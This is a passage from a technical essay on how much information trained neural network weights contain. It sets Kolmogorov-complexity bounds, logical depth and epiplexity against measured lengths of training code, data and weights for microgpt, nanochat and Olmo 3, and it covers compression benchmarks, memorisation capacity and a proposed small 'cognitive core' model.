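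No program can compute K for every string. Gregory Chaitin proved that any system of axioms has a limit L such that it cannot prove that any particular string's complexity is greater than L, even though nearly all long strings exceed it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) puts this limit at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, or about a paragraph of text. So nobody will ever prove that the weights of a particular network have no description shorter than a page. If "irredeemably complex" means that no short description exists, Sutton's claim is unprovable for any given mind. It is much easier to prove that x has a short description, because one short program that prints x is enough.

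### What training does to the length

Training is such a program. Suppose that it is deterministic, so that a recipe A, data D and a seed s always produce the same weights w. The seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, which supplies the initial weights and the order of the data. Take the shortest programs for A, D and s, put them one after another, and add a fixed routine that runs all three and applies the recipe to the data and the seed. The combined program prints w, so

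K(w) ≤ K(A) + K(D) + K(s) + c

where c is the length of the joining routine. (The programs must be self-delimiting, so that the machine can tell where each one ends.) If the data come free, their program drops out:

K(w|D) ≤ K(A) + K(s) + c

The number of weights affects the right-hand side only as a setting inside A, where "7 billion" takes a few dozen bits to write.

The weights of an untrained network look random but have a very short description. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each fill 14 GB, yet a few lines of code and a 32-bit seed can reproduce the whole file. The weights come from a pseudorandom generator. The main one in JAX, a widely used software library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key, as Finzi and colleagues explain. Ordinary compression software would save some space, because initial weights cluster near zero, but it would never find the seed.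 Someone who knew the code could find a 32-bit seed by trying all 4.3 billion possibilities, but no computer could do this for a 256-bit seed.

Training then changes the 14 GB of numbers until the model can write English, but the bound on K(w|D) grows only by the length of the code for the loss and the update. The text, the recipe and the seed together therefore describe the weights completely, and in this sense the weights of a language model have a short description.

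The weights have no known short description without the training text. Suppose the model trains on 140 billion tokens, or 20 per weight. Finzi and colleagues use a scaling law in which the loss never falls below 1.69 nats per token, or about 2.4 bits, at any scale. At that rate, even an ideal predictor would need about 43 GB to store the training text. Storing the weights directly takes only 14 GB, so the bound based on describing the data is true but useless for this model.

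The same accounting limits how much trial and error can have added to the recipe, because whatever researchers learned from the tinkering that Sutton describes has to fit into A. Specifying that the 2017 transformer's learning rate rises for 4,000 steps takes fewer than 30 bits, and picking the best of 1,000 candidate settings adds about 10 bits. These few bits may still have been essential and hard to find.

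Real training runs are often not exactly repeatable, because computer arithmetic rounds its results and the order of additions therefore matters. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice leaves 2,048, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 2,050. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences spread over thousands of steps. Training then has another input, a record h of how the hardware resolved each of these choices:

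K(w|D) ≤ K(A) + K(s) + K(h) + c

The record could be long, though one longer than the weights would be pointless. Engineers can usually remove the term by forcing a fixed order of operations, though this slows training somewhat. h describes chance differences in timing on a chip. If two runs that differ only in h produce equally good models, h determines which one we get without explaining why it is good.

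### Data from the rules and data from the world

AlphaZero doesn't need a D from outside. It trains on its own games, so the recipe generates the data from the rules of the game, R. The bound becomes

K(w) ≤ K(A) + K(R) + K(s) + c

Finzi and colleagues say that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, while the network has tens of millions of parameters. These weights have a short description that doesn't depend on any separately supplied text or record of games.

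Lillicrap and Kording write that "the bulk of the information" needed to specify a working model comes from the world, and they count AlphaGo among the systems whose parameters come mostly from data that cannot be compressed. The original AlphaGo did learn partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned openings and tactics through computation, which makes them counterexamples to the general claim. The claim is right about balloons and clowns, which no amount of computing from simple rules is known to reproduce. A more accurate version would be that a trained system needs as much information from the world as its task depends on, which is a great deal for language but only a few hundred bytes for chess.

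AlphaZero also weakens Sutton's view that minds are complex because the outside world is complex. AlphaZero's world is tiny, but its weights are still unreadable. An unreadable network is therefore weak evidence that the domain it learned has no simple rules.

Many language models fall between the two cases. When developers train a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model generates the answers itself, so this stage adds to the description only the problems, the program that checks the answers and some random choices. The pretraining text still makes up most of the description.

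Even that text might have a short description. Finzi and colleagues mention that a simulation of basic physics could in principle reproduce natural data. The simulation would need the initial state of the universe, the outcome of every truly random event and the location of each document. Its program length is unknown, and nobody could run it.

*Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) derives a different bound that doesn't involve gradient descent. Draw weight settings at random until one fits the training set without error. If a fraction P of all settings fit, this takes about 1/P draws, and the seed and the number of the successful draw are enough to describe the result. The length is about

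log₂(1/P)

plus a small term. If one setting in 2^1,000 fits, the description takes about 1,000 bits, however many weights the network has. With a suitable generator, the person who receives the description can jump straight to the right draw. But the person who writes it has to search through about 2^1,000 networks, which is impossible. A description can be short and quick to run even though nobody can ever find it. The bound also applies to a typical network that fits the data, which may not be the one that training finds.

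### Running time, structure and noise

K(x) doesn't account for running time, so it doesn't matter whether a program finishes in a day or takes billions of years. A low K is therefore weak evidence of understanding. For example, a program that plays perfect Go by trying every continuation also has a low K, even though it would take far too long to run.

Charles Bennett's logical depth, which he introduced in 1988, adds the missing quantity. It is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is nearly as short as possible:

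depth(x) = min { time(p) : p prints x and |p| ≤ K(x) + b }

where b is a small allowance. Random strings are shallow, because the quickest way to print one is to quote it. A string of zeros is shallow too. Deep strings have a short description that takes a long time to unfold.

Given the training text, a trained network and an untrained one differ little in K but greatly in depth. Both have short descriptions, and the bounds on K differ by perhaps a page of code. But generating 7 billion initial weights takes something like a trillion operations, while training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, or 6 × 10²¹ operations for 140 billion tokens. Once the text is available, training therefore adds mainly depth to the weights and very little information. The claim about depth assumes that no comparably short program reaches the same weights faster, which nobody can rule out. Someone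 who has the recipe and the text but no computers has a complete description of the model but can't use it.

Another approach is to limit the program's running time. Time-bounded complexity, Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. A short program can produce AlphaZero's weights given thousands of hours on specialised chips, but a player who has to move within a second needs the finished weights, which are megabytes long. A time limit can also make it much harder to compute one thing from another than the reverse. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but no one knows a quick way to recover them from the product, although a short program can do it given unlimited time. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that recent research links the difficulty of computing time-bounded complexity to one-way functions of this kind.

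Neither measure separates the part of a description that states a pattern from the part that records random detail. Take a string of 1,000 tokens, of which 750 are A and 250 are B in random order. We can describe it in two parts. The first part, the structure, specifies the set of all strings with those counts, which takes perhaps 20 or 30 bits. The second part, the noise, identifies the string within that set, which takes about 806 bits because the set has about 2^806 members. A model with a single weight for the share of A's learns the structure but can't compress the noise.

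*Sophistication* turns this split into a definition. It is the complexity of the simplest set S in which x looks like a random member:

soph(x) = min { K(S) : x is in S and K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c }

The condition means that, given S, no description of x is much shorter than its position in the set. A million coin tosses have almost no sophistication, because S can be the set of all strings of that length. A million alternating digits also have almost none, because S can contain just that string, which a short program prints.

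However, sophistication doesn't measure the knowledge in AlphaZero's weights. The sophistication of a string x can't be much higher than K(x), because a set containing only x always satisfies the condition. Since a short program prints AlphaZero's weights, they have almost no sophistication, although they hold enough knowledge of chess to beat any human. Chaitin's limit also applies to sophistication, so no one can prove that a particular string's sophistication is high.

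### Structure that a limited observer can extract

Finzi and colleagues argue that these measures fail because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Their alternative is *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible data X, and generate samples, within T steps. Among these they choose the one that minimises

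|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. For the program that minimizes their sum, the first term is the data's epiplexity and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Structure is therefore the information that reduces the sum when it is written into the program, and the rest is noise to an observer with the same time limit.

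Finzi and colleagues prove that when a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into n bits, the output has nearly n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time. For someone who knows the seed, the output contains no noise.

They also tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, numbered 0 to 255. They trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the loss fell quickly to its minimum, because the behaviour is periodic and there is little to learn. Under rule 30 the loss never improved, and the output was effectively noise to the models. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly as the models got more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high.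 The three programs that generated these data differ by only a few bits, so Kolmogorov complexity barely distinguishes them.

A further experiment with rule 54 shows that learned structure can substitute for computation. Some models predicted the state after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out the intermediate states. With little computation, the direct models did better, probably by learning which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Past a certain amount, the step-by-step models suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned the simple rule and were running it. AlphaZero's weights similarly hold what a player needs to know when there isn't time to search the whole game.

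Sutton's "irredeemably complex" could then mean complex for any observer that could exist. This version of his claim is plausible for natural text. Finzi and colleagues expect that, for achievable amounts of computation, using more will reveal more structure in natural data rather than a simple underlying rule.

Their results also bear on whether a model trained on human text can only copy what people did. A mystery writer may choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues. To test this, the researchers generated sequences of eight symbols from a random table of transition probabilities and gave a transformer the table with some entries hidden. The trained model reached the lowest loss that theory allows, which requires using the visible entries and estimating the hidden ones from the sequence. The program that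 generated the sequences never had to infer anything, so prediction can require a skill that the process behind the data never used. This counts against the idea that imitation can only reproduce its source, though it doesn't answer Sutton's complaint that language models get no feedback from the world.

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model has learned anything useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written with the final board either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the models trained on board-first games were much better at estimating which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

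The theory behind epiplexity is also less developed than the experiments. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They acknowledge that this is far slower than the growth they estimate for some natural data. Because nobody can search all programs, they estimate epiplexity by training transformers with the Adam optimizer. Their estimates measure the structure that this recipe extracts, so they aren't an independent check on how much it misses.

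### Sending a model without sending its weights

K(w|D) doesn't count the bits needed to describe the data, but a theory of learning should. The obvious way to count them is with a two-part code, which sends the weights first and then the data encoded with their help. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, describe why this works badly for neural networks: a million 32-bit weights take 32 million bits to send, about 200 times as many as it takes to send the labels of a standard set of 50,000 images without a model.

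A prequential code avoids sending the weights. Suppose that Alice wants to send a text to Bob. She first sends the training program, including the architecture, the update rule and the seed, so both of them can construct the same initial weights w₀. The model assigns a probability to every possible first token. Shannon showed that a sender can encode an event of probability p in −log₂ p bits, with a rounding cost of at most about one bit for the whole message. Alice sends the first token at that price. Bob decodes it, and both of them train on it, which gives them identical weights w₁. They use these for the second token, and so on to the end. The total length is

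L = |program| + Σ −log₂ p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1), w_(t−1))

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Each term is the model's loss on a token it has not yet trained on.

For example, the one-weight model from earlier, with w₀ = 0 and a learning rate of 1, encodes the four tokens of the text A A B A in 1, 0.68, 1.77 and 0.88 bits, or 4.33 bits in all. That is more than the 4 bits needed with no model, because four tokens are too few for learning to reduce the total. For 1,000 tokens of which three-quarters are A, a good learning procedure needs about 811 bits for the text, plus roughly 5 more because it has to learn the proportion as it goes.

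At the end Bob has the text and the trained weights, although Alice never sent a weight. Therefore

K(D, w) ≤ L + c

The scheme works only if Alice's and Bob's copies of the model stay identical. If Bob's hardware rounded a single sum differently, his probabilities could drift from Alice's, and he would then decode the message incorrectly. For a language model that sees its text once, the code length is the total of the losses recorded during training. Blier and Ollivier found that this code was far shorter for image labels than the alternatives they tried.

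The formula gives the number of bits needed to encode the text and model together. To find the model's share, *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) subtracts the complexity of the data given the model from the joint complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the result as the area under the loss curve and above its final level. Suppose the loss averages 3 bits per token over a run of 140 billion tokens and ends at 2.8. The text and model together take 420 billion bits, and the text given the final model takes 392 billion. The difference is 28 billion bits, or 3.5 GB, a quarter of the space that 7 billion 16-bit weights take up.

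This subtraction gives only an estimate. Finzi and colleagues point out that both numbers are upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. If the true lengths were 10 and 4, the model would account for 6, but subtracting upper bounds of 11 and 9 would give 2.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) support part of the estimate by proving that the expected difference is at least the description length of the trained weights. They measure that length with a code based on how often the training procedure produces each possible set of weights. Their theorem requires a network that fits its training labels almost perfectly. Language models that read their text once fit it much less closely, so for them the subtraction remains a heuristic.

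A prequential code also includes information the model never learns. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits the code's expected length into the entropy of the data and the total shortfall of the model's predictions. The entropy term keeps growing even after the model stops improving.

Their alternative trains a student model on text that the student generates itself. A shared seed determines a numbered list of candidate texts, and a better-trained teacher picks one for the student to learn from. Alice sends only its number. If the student's distribution is P and the teacher's is Q, this costs about

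KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x))

bits, which is close to zero when the two agree. Bob needs neither the teacher nor the original text to rebuild the student. The result is a valid outright description of a working language model, in which the world's contribution consists of the teacher's choices. Strictly, though, it describes the student and not the teacher. Finding the chosen candidates would also take far too long in practice, so Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the code without actually sending a model.

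### What the bounds leave to judgement

The claim that the intelligence is all in the weights can't mean that they contain much information beyond the recipe and the text, because the bound on K(w|D) rules that out. It has to be a claim about computation. Training performs computation that nobody knows how to avoid, and the weights store the result in a form that allows quick answers. This claim is reasonable, but it is compatible with the recipe being a compact theory of how that computation gets done.

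We can separately choose whether to count the training text as part of the theory. If we include it, the theory would fill a library, and every new collection of documents would need a new theory. Without the text, the theory is short enough to teach, but we can't use it to predict which facts a particular model will know.

Even the length of the recipe depends on the programming language used to write it. Changing languages alters the length of the shortest program by at most a constant that doesn't grow with the data, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. A language could describe a particular model in one word by including a command that prints its weights. A fair count has to use a general-purpose language chosen without the answer in mind, and it has to include any library the program needs.

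## Measured lengths of programs, data and weights

Information theory limits how long a description of the weights needs to be, but we have to measure the length of an actual recipe by counting, and the result depends on how much of the surrounding engineering we include. The shortest complete example has around 10,000 characters. The programs behind useful models are much longer, though still tiny compared with their weights and training text.

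### A complete recipe in 200 lines

Karpathy's microgpt trains on a file of 32,033 first names. Each letter is a token, and one more token marks where a name begins and ends, so the vocabulary has 27 tokens. The network has one layer with four attention heads and represents each position with 16 numbers. Training for 1,000 steps, with one name per step, takes about a minute on a laptop. The script then generates new names such as "kamon", "vialan" and "karia".

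The network has 4,192 weights: 432 in the table of token vectors, 256 in the table of positions, 1,024 in the attention matrices, 2,048 in the feed-forward step and 432 in the output matrix.

Larger systems rely on a library such as PyTorch to compute gradients, but Karpathy computes them in a few dozen lines of code that record every addition and multiplication and then apply the chain rule backwards. Line counts are a crude measure, and one commenter on his code posted a variant in 117 lines. The original is about 80,000 bits long before compression, at 8 bits per character.

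### When the weights repay their length

Suppose that Alice sends Bob the file of names as a two-part code, with microgpt's trained weights first. A model that spread its probability evenly over 27 tokens would have a loss of ln 27, or 3.30 nats. Karpathy reports that training lowers this to about 2.37. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits, so the saving is

(3.30 − 2.37) / 0.693 ≈ 1.34 bits per token

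The 4,192 weights take 32 bits each, or 134,144 bits in total. Using them to predict the file saves that many bits after about 100,000 tokens. If Alice has to send the program too, the savings cover both after about 160,000 tokens. The whole file has about 228,000 tokens to predict, so sending both would shorten the total message.

However, the 2.37 figure is unreliable. The script prints the loss on one name at a time, and in the first 13 steps of Karpathy's own run that loss varied between 2.80 and 3.42. Kartones's *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT* describes a slightly modified copy with the same settings that finished at 2.65. At that loss the saving is only 0.93 bits per token, or about 213,000 bits over the whole file, which is almost exactly the combined length of the weights and the program. A reliable figure would have to be an average over many names that the model had never seen.

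Uniform guessing is also an easy baseline to beat. Karpathy suggests learning the code by starting with a table that counts how often each letter follows another. In his earlier makemore lectures, a table like this reached a loss of 2.45 nats on the same names. It has 27 × 27 = 729 entries, so its savings over uniform guessing cover its own length after about 19,000 tokens. For a file this small, Alice would do better to send the table than the transformer.

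With a prequential code, Alice would not send the weights, and saving 1.34 bits per token would make up for the program's 80,000 bits after about 60,000 tokens. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because the model saves little while it is still learning. Karpathy's run stops after roughly 7,100 tokens, which is far too few, but changing one number in the script would make it run through the entire file.

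### Whether everything else is efficiency

Karpathy claims that everything beyond these 200 lines is efficiency, which is easy to accept for some improvements. For example, another commenter on his code rewrote it with matrix operations and hand-derived gradients, and the new version learned the same thing while running about 250 times faster.

A program must be fast to be useful for training large models. At 6 operations per weight per token, microgpt's training run needs about 180 million operations, and it performs about 3 million per second. Pretraining a model with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁴ operations, which would take 11 billion years at microgpt's speed.

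So the claim is true for Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores running time, but false for time-bounded complexity. If training has to finish within a year, the shortest adequate program must include code for using graphics processors and dividing the work among them. For the same reason, microgpt by itself doesn't meet the sufficiency condition. Without the faster versions, no one would have discovered what the recipe can do.

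Karpathy's list of what changes in a commercial system also includes steps that do more than save time. Developers remove duplicate documents, filter the rest for quality and choose how much of each kind to use. They tune the optimizer's settings, which he says must suit the size of the model and the batch. After pretraining, they train the model further with curated conversations and reinforcement learning. As he says, none of this changes the basic algorithm, but someone who had only the algorithm would not get an equally good model, however long they ran it.

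This suggests that the recipe should include everything a person would need to be told to get an equally good model, but not things that only make the process faster. It can omit most library code, since microgpt replaces the essential part of a library with a few dozen lines. It must include tuned settings, filters and scoring programs.

### From nanochat to a full pipeline

Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) is a small working version of a system like ChatGPT. Its code trains a tokenizer, pretrains and fine-tunes a model, evaluates it and provides a web page for talking to it. An early version had 8,304 lines in 44 files, or 333,989 characters. Another 2,004 lines listed the exact versions of the outside packages it needed. Much of the code, including the web server and the tests of the finished model, has no effect on the weights.

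The cheapest version of nanochat costs about $100 to train, taking four hours on eight H100 graphics processors. According to Willison's *nanochat*, it learns from about 24 GB of text and has around 561 million weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 1.1 GB, about 3,400 times the size of the code.

The resulting model is weak. It scored 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, and under 8% on grade-school math problems. Karpathy compares it to a kindergartener. But training a stronger one hardly lengthens the program. To train a model slightly better than GPT-2, a user edits three settings in the script: the amount of data, the number of layers and the number of examples each processor handles at once.

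A 2026 version of *nanochat* has the user choose one number, the depth of the network. Formulas in the code then set the width, number of attention heads, learning rates, length of training and the other settings. Picking a depth between 1 and 64 takes 6 bits. The formulas are also part of the recipe, and people arrived at them by running many experiments, but they are short and apply to a whole family of models.

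The pipelines for competitive models are much longer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The Allen Institute for AI has released their code, data and intermediate weights. The network is still a decoder of the 2017 type. The main change is that in three of every four layers, each position can draw on only the previous 4,096 tokens. The larger model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and on another 100 billion that included many long documents. Three rounds of post-training followed, using worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning.

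The software for all this is in seven repositories: two for training, three for preparing data and two for evaluation. Even if it were 100 times as long as nanochat's code, it would take up 33 MB, while the larger model's weights take up 64 GB at 16 bits per weight.

| | microgpt | nanochat ($100 version) | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | about 10 KB | 334 KB | seven repositories |
| Pretraining text | 0.23 MB | about 24 GB | about 25 TB |
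| Weights | 17 KB at 32 bits | 1.1 GB at 16 bits | 64 GB at 16 bits |

### The cost of choosing data and settings

Most of the added complexity in Olmo 3 comes from selecting data. Ettinger and colleagues began with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. One classifier sorted these into 24 topics, and another scored their quality. Dividing each topic into 20 quality levels gave 480 subsets.

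To decide how much to take from each topic, they then trained many networks of 30 million weights, each on a different mixture, and fitted formulas that predicted performance from the proportions. They used these formulas to search for the best mixture, and allowed the highest-quality documents to appear up to seven times. At 10 bits for each of the 480 subsets, the final choice takes 4,800 bits, or only 600 bytes.

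The quality classifier involves more than 600 bytes of human judgement. Ettinger and colleagues trained it to prefer documents that resemble chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions, and to reject text that resembles a sample of ordinary web pages. The training examples count as data by our definition, but researchers chose them according to their view of what good text looks like. This is the kind of built-in knowledge Sutton warns about, although it concerns the choice of training text rather than methods of reasoning.

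Data selection affects which abilities a model ends up with, as well as how quickly it trains. When nanochat's developers switched to a different dataset, the time to reach GPT-2's level fell from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. But Ettinger and colleagues found that their optimized mixture of web topics worsened results on 13 of 54 test tasks. They could also get mixtures that favoured general questions, mathematics or coding by changing the tests they optimized for.

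The few bits that settings add can be expensive to find. For the worked-examples stage, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 processors for 36 hours. At their price of $2 per processor-hour, the four runs cost about $74,000 to choose among four options, which is 2 bits of information. They say they needed several experiments because the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is less developed. With a good theory, they could have calculated those 2 bits.

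In reinforcement learning, the scoring program can be a few lines long for a mathematics problem with a known answer. A coding problem needs tests, which someone has to write or generate. Open-ended conversation may need another model as a judge, and that model's weights then influence the result. The problems and tests count as data, and the scoring program counts as part of the recipe. If the judge has billions of weights, the recipe is short only when those weights are left out of the count.

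About 58 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second stage were synthetic, including reasoning written by models such as QwQ and Gemini. Olmo 3 is fully open in the sense that anyone can download this text and repeat the training, but they can't repeat the training of models such as Gemini, whose recipe Google has not published.

### Compression with and without the weights

Compression tests measure the recipe and the weights by the same standard. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments on image labels, the receiver already had the images and the training procedure, so the sender had to send only the labels. Without a model, the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, took 166,000 bits. Sending a trained network at 32 bits per weight took 428 million bits. A variational code, which describes each weight only as precisely as it needs, reduced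 the total to 89,000 bits. The prequential code needed 45,000 bits.

For the last figure, Blier and Ollivier sent the labels in blocks and retrained a network from scratch on all the labels sent so far before encoding the next block. On handwritten digits, the same method reduced the labels from 199,000 bits to about 4,100. These results show that networks with millions of weights can learn from few examples, and that the weights don't have to be sent. They don't show how the total would compare if the program also had to be sent.

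Matt Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark ranks entries by the size of the compressed file plus the size of the decompressor. The original file is the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. Fabrice Bellard's NNCP compresses this text with a prequential code, using a transformer that starts from random weights. Its total is about 107 million bytes, including about 0.6 million for the decompressor. The common compression program gzip needs about 323 million.

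NNCP gives the cleanest measurement of what a training recipe contributes, because it starts with no information about English and learns everything from the file it is compressing. Its network has nearly 200 million weights, which at 16 bits each would take up more than three times as much space as the compressed file. Decompression takes as long as compression, which is days on a graphics processor.

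Byron Knoll's cmix combines the predictions of many specialised models and a small recurrent network, and its total is only about 1% larger than the transformer's. A great deal of hand engineering can therefore still nearly match a transformer on a billion bytes of text. Nobody would run cmix on trillions of tokens, so the comparison doesn't extend to that scale.

Large pretrained models compress better only if the size of their weights isn't counted. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) used the predictions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, to compress the same Wikipedia file to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also compressed images and speech more than standard formats did. It reduced image patches to 43.4% of their size, while PNG reduced them to 58.5%.

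At 2 bytes per weight, however, Chinchilla occupies 140 GB. Adding this to the compressed version of a 1 GB file gives 14,008% of the file's original size. Delétang and colleagues also trained a transformer with 3.2 million weights on a tenth of the file. It compressed the file to 17.0% of its original size, or 17.7% with its weights included. Chinchilla therefore compresses the file much better than the smaller transformer when weights are excluded, but far worse when they are included.

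The reversal depends on the amount of text. Chinchilla saves 0.24 GB per gigabyte compared with gzip, so its total savings would equal the size of its weights after about 580 GB of similar text. Its training set was roughly ten times that size. A large model can therefore be a good description of a large part of the internet even though it is too long to describe one encyclopedia efficiently. This problem doesn't arise with NNCP, because its 10.7% already includes everything the receiver needs.

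### How far the weights can shrink

A file of 16-bit weights is longer than it needs to be, and two kinds of experiment indicate by how much. One fills a network with information and measures how much it holds.

Allen-Zhu and Li did this with invented people in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They drew each person's birth date, university, employer and other attributes at random, so they could calculate exactly how many bits of fact the biographies contained. Models stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training did not change the limit, but rounding them to 4 bits lowered it to about 0.7 bits per weight.

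In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks on random sequences, which a model can memorise but not generalise from. The networks' capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 doubled the file size but raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Their figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's, but it measures raw memory for sequences, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li measured facts that the model can state.

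At 3.6 bits per weight, the larger Olmo 3 model could hold at most 14 GB. Spread over its 5.5 trillion training tokens, this is 0.02 bits per token, so the model cannot have stored most of the text word for word. Memorisation also sets a minimum description length. If a network has memorised 2 random bits per weight, no description of it can be shorter than 2 bits per weight unless the receiver already has the memorised facts. For microgpt, 3.6 bits per weight would reduce the length of the weights from 134,000 bits to about 15,000. After 11,000 tokens, the weights would have saved as many bits in encoding the data as they take to describe, but nobody has measured the capacity of a network that small.

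The other kind of experiment lowers the precision of the weights until the model gets worse. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that rounding the weights after training harms models more when they have trained on more text per weight. Past some point, extra training makes the rounded model worse, even though the unrounded model keeps improving. This may be because longer training stores more information in each weight, leaving fewer digits that can be removed without harm.

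Training at low precision from the start works better. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restricts almost every weight to −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per weight. At 3 billion weights, these models matched ordinary models of the same size trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Modern models train on far more text, so the result may not hold for them.

Together, these methods shrink a model by about a factor of ten. Even if the larger Olmo 3 model still worked at 1.58 bits per weight, it would occupy 6.3 GB, almost 20,000 times as much as nanochat's code. Lillicrap and Kording's premise that a capable trained network has no compact description has therefore held up in practice, at least for descriptions that don't include the training text.

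### A small core for reasoning

Karpathy has proposed that only part of a model has to be large. In June 2025 he described a *cognitive core*, a model with a few billion weights that sacrifices as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible for ability and looks up facts when needed. In an interview with Patel that October, he said current models use too much of their capacity to remember training text, most of which is poor. He thought a core of about a billion weights might be enough with better data.

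If he is right, both answers about where intelligence lies are partly correct. The facts about balloons and clowns would remain incompressible, as Lillicrap and Kording argue, but the ability to reason about them would have a much shorter description than the size of today's weights suggests.

Pruning experiments support the proposal. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, removed weights from trained models and compared models of different sizes. Cutting the size by more than 30% clearly damaged the recall of facts from training, but cuts of 60 to 70% largely preserved the ability to use information in the prompt.

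The two sizes of Olmo 3 give a more mixed picture. They trained on nearly the same text, and the smaller has less than a quarter of the weights. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for the models before post-training:

| Test | 32B | 7B | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 49.0 | 32.6 | 33% |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 75.3 | 60.4 | 20% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 43.8 | 40.0 | 9% |
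| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 80.6 | 75.5 | 6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.8 | 49.1 | 25% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 77.6 | 63.5 | 18% |

The smaller model keeps most of the larger model's mathematical ability but loses more of its factual knowledge, as Karpathy would expect. But it loses as much on programming and varied reasoning as on trivia. Mathematics may also be a special case, since almost a fifth of the text in the second training stage was synthetic mathematics problems.

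Post-training gives stronger evidence that reasoning and knowledge can change separately. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, while the previous Olmo model with the same number of weights scored 0.9. On PopQA, a test of facts about many obscure subjects, it scored 30.9, compared with 37.2 for the earlier model. Some of the improvement in mathematics comes from letting the model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which does little to supply facts it never stored.

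Other results suggest that knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of trained models' weights most involved in memorisation. Logical reasoning survived, but arithmetic and factual recall got worse. A model that has memorised its multiplication tables evidently relies on them when it calculates, as people do. Programming also requires knowing the names of a library's functions, and a core that had to look up every one would be slow.

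Patel objected that Karpathy's estimate might be too high. He pointed out that OpenAI's open model with 20 billion weights outperformed the original GPT-4, which reportedly had more than a trillion, and asked why models should stop shrinking at a billion. Karpathy replied that a core still needs some basic knowledge to think and to know what to look up. Small models have also improved partly by learning from text that larger ones wrote or filtered, so training a small core may require a large model.

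A core with a billion weights at 2 bits each would fit in 250 MB, which is small enough for a phone but about 750 times as long as nanochat's code. Karpathy's proposal would greatly reduce the storage and compute the weights need, but nobody has shown that it would make them easier to understand.

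## Experiments that change one part of the recipe

The specificity condition requires that a recipe's particular choices matter, which can't be shown by counting its characters. Testing this means changing one part of the recipe and keeping the rest fixed. That is hard to do cleanly, because a new architecture may need a different learning rate, and a new update rule may work badly with the old starting weights.

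### Other architectures

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared how ten architectures improve with scale. Some were variants of the transformer, such as the Performer, which approximates attention with less computation. Others dropped attention, such as dynamic convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, and MLP-Mixers, which pass information between positions through ordinary feed-forward layers. The choice of architecture affected how performance changed with scale, and the best architecture at one scale was not always the best at another. The ranking is now mostly of historical interest, but a comparison at one scale still can't settle which architecture is better.

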